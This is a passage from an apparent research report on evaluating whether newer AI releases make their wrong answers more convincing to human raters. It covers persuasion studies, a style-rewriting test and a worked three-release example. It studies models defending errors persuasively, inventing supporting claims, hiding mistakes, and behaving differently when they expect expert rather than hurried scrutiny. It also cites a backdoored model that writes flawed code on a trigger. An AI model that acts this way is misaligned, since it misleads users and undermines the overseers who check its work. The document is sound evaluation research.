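*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how well AI models and people changed opinions on British policies. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, apparently because they made many more factual claims. The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across the study's conditions, whereas the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or invented things had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

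Falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information in the 2025 study of political persuasion described earlier, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. Making more claims doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed the paper's accuracy threshold. That result comes from one model, but it suggests that newer models can persuade people mostly with accurate information.

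Persuading someone about politics differs from passing a correctness check because a policy question has no verifiably correct answer, so someone who changes their opinion hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The participants also weren't asked to catch errors.

The questions that Jones and colleagues used had right answers, but their models argued more successfully for the truth than for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult questions, though. In a preliminary test, people choosing between two options got 47% right, so most participants probably knew too little to resist a bad argument. True claims may have a larger advantage with raters who know the subject or can look things up.

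### The rewriting test

Presentation can affect approval even when the answer stays the same. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, while others also saw some form of explanation. The published figures imply these approval rates:

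| What participants saw | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their data support this only weakly, because the explanations raised approval of right answers more than approval of wrong ones. The five-point rise for wrong answers could easily be due to chance, since each group gave only about 100 verdicts on them.

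The rewriting test reverses this design by keeping the error and removing the presentation:

1. Collect matched wrong answers from the older and the newer release.
2. Rewrite them all in one plain style, with the same formality, formatting and degree of confidence. Keep every claim and every step of the reasoning.
3. Have a reviewer with the key confirm that each error is still there and is no easier or harder to find.
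4. Give the original and plain versions to raters from the same group, with nobody seeing the same question twice.
5. Compare the difference in false approval between the releases before and after rewriting.

The share of the difference that style accounts for is then

1 − (difference in plain style / difference in original style)

If raters approve the newer release's wrong answers more often than the older release's, by 10 percentage points in the original style and 4 in the plain style, style accounts for 60% of the difference.

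The test should also record raters' confidence, because style may change how confident they are without changing their verdict. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, raters approved more wrong answers with full confidence after the model's training. In the programming task, most of the increase in approvals of wrong answers was at 75% confidence.

#### When rewriting changes too much

Language models can do the rewriting cheaply, but they change more than they are told to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked a model to change only the sentiment of a text and found that it also corrected typing errors. Unrequested changes like these could spoil a test of approval. If the rewriter repairs a contradiction in the older release's answer, raters will approve that answer more often, and the difference in approval between the releases will shrink even if style did not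 cause it.

Reber and colleagues account for a rewriter's unwanted changes by rewriting twice. In a test of approval, the rewriter would put each answer into the plain style and then back into its original style. Raters would compare the plain version with the restored one, since both contain unwanted changes. The method assumes that these changes are equally likely in both directions and have the same effect whatever the style. Reber and colleagues designed it for reward models, so evaluators would need to check that it works with human raters.

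The interpretation also depends on which release's false approval rate changes. If the newer release owes its advantage to polish, its rate should fall when its answers are rewritten in the plain style. If the older release's rate rises instead, raters may have been noticing errors because of its clumsy writing, or the rewriter may have hidden some errors.

In a similar experiment, *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student mathematics solutions that an AI judge had graded very inaccurately and rewrote them in a standard format without changing their logic. The judge still made large errors on 64 of them (88.9%), so the students' style wasn't the main problem. It might have graded some of the other eight more accurately on a second attempt even without the rewrite, because the researchers had selected cases where it did badly. A study of approval should therefore also collect new ratings of unchanged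 answers.

#### What a null result leaves open

If the difference between the releases is just as large in the plain style, the newer release may be more convincing because it offers more supporting claims, such as invented statistics. The plain version keeps these claims because they are content, not style. A second, bare version that keeps only the steps leading to the wrong conclusion can test whether they are responsible. If the difference disappears in the bare version, the extra claims caused it.

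If the difference remains in the bare version, the newer release's errors themselves are probably harder to spot. Training may have removed the obvious errors or taught the model to hide them, and rewriting can't distinguish between these causes.

The study may also be too small to tell whether rewriting removes a ten-point difference. Evaluators need about 3,080 verdicts in total to show that it does, or fewer if they match answers by question.

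### More convincing, trained to convince, or trying to mislead?

A positive rewriting test shows that a release's wrong answers have become more convincing. It does not by itself show that training selected for this or that the model aims to mislead.

Models can become more convincing without being rewarded for it. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same training in ordinary conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to build a model added 1.83 points to its persuasive effect. A larger release might therefore defend its mistakes more persuasively simply because it is more capable.

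The same study compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which were thought to be the same size but had different post-training. The later version moved opinions by 3.5 points more, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The new training probably caused both changes, but outsiders don't know what it rewarded. To show that rewarding approval was responsible, researchers need experiments that vary the reward, such as the control trained on correct answers, or checkpoints saved before and after the relevant training stage.

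The gap can't show that a model aims to mislead. A model that believes its wrong answer and explains it well gets the same ratings as one that knows the answer is wrong and hides this. Similarly, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that persuasion experiments measure changes in belief or behaviour without tracking how often models use manipulative tactics. In the conspiracy experiments, the intention to mislead came from the researchers' instructions.

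Wen and colleagues used a probe, a small program meant to detect bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe had separated bad outputs from good ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than chance on the programming model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF. Perhaps that model had no deceptive aim, or perhaps the probe couldn't detect one that arose in a different way.

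Better evidence would come from testing the model on questions it has been shown to be able to answer. Evaluators could tell it in some trials that an expert will check its work, and in others that a hurried reader will. A model that is honestly mistaken should make the same errors in both cases. If the model instead gave the expert the right answer and the hurried reader a well-defended wrong one, that would suggest it was exploiting the weaker check. Even then, it might be trying less hard when it expects less scrutiny, so the evaluators would also need to show that the wrong answers took as much work as the right ones.

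### Three releases, step by step

In a new hypothetical example, releases A, B and C each answer all of the same 1,000 questions. One group of raters sees all the answers mixed together, without release labels, and judges only whether each final answer is right. Experts have rechecked every answer marked wrong.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate of right answers | 80% | 85% | 85% |
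| False approval rate | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 73% | 79% |
| Approval–correctness gap | 10 points | 13 points | 19 points |

The gap widens twice, and the false approval rate rises by 15 points each time. The design rules out, as explanations, rater drift, fewer abstentions, and strengths in the answers that the key doesn't cover. The experts' review makes errors in the key unlikely. Harder questions or subtler errors could still explain the increases.

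A and B both failed the same 330 questions. Raters approved 52% of A's answers to these questions and 54% of B's. If verdicts on paired answers have a correlation of 0.5, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about five points. Most of the apparent 15-point rise came from a change in which questions the models failed, because B correctly answered many of the questions on which A's errors were easy to spot.

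B and C both got 350 questions wrong, and here the difference doesn't disappear. Raters approved 56% of B's answers and 70% of C's, a rise of 14 points with a similar margin of error. The evaluators therefore put these answers through the rewriting test:

| Version | B | C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 70% | 14 points |
| Plain style, all claims kept | 54% | 59% | 5 points |
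| Bare reasoning | 53% | 56% | 3 points |

The plain style removes 9 of the 14 points (64%), with a margin of error of about seven points. Most of the change comes from a fall in C's rate, as expected if C's style was winning approval. Removing the extra claims cuts another two points, leaving three. Both figures are too small to distinguish from chance, so the evaluators can't tell whether C's supporting claims or better-hidden errors also contributed.

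The widening of the gap from A to B is not evidence that B's errors are more convincing than A's, although a rise of a few points is possible. C's errors are more convincing than B's, probably mainly because of style. The evaluators don't know how C's developer trained it, so they can't say whether rewards for approval produced that style. They would need a checkpoint of C from before its preference training to find out. They also can't tell from their ratings whether C was trying to mislead anyone.
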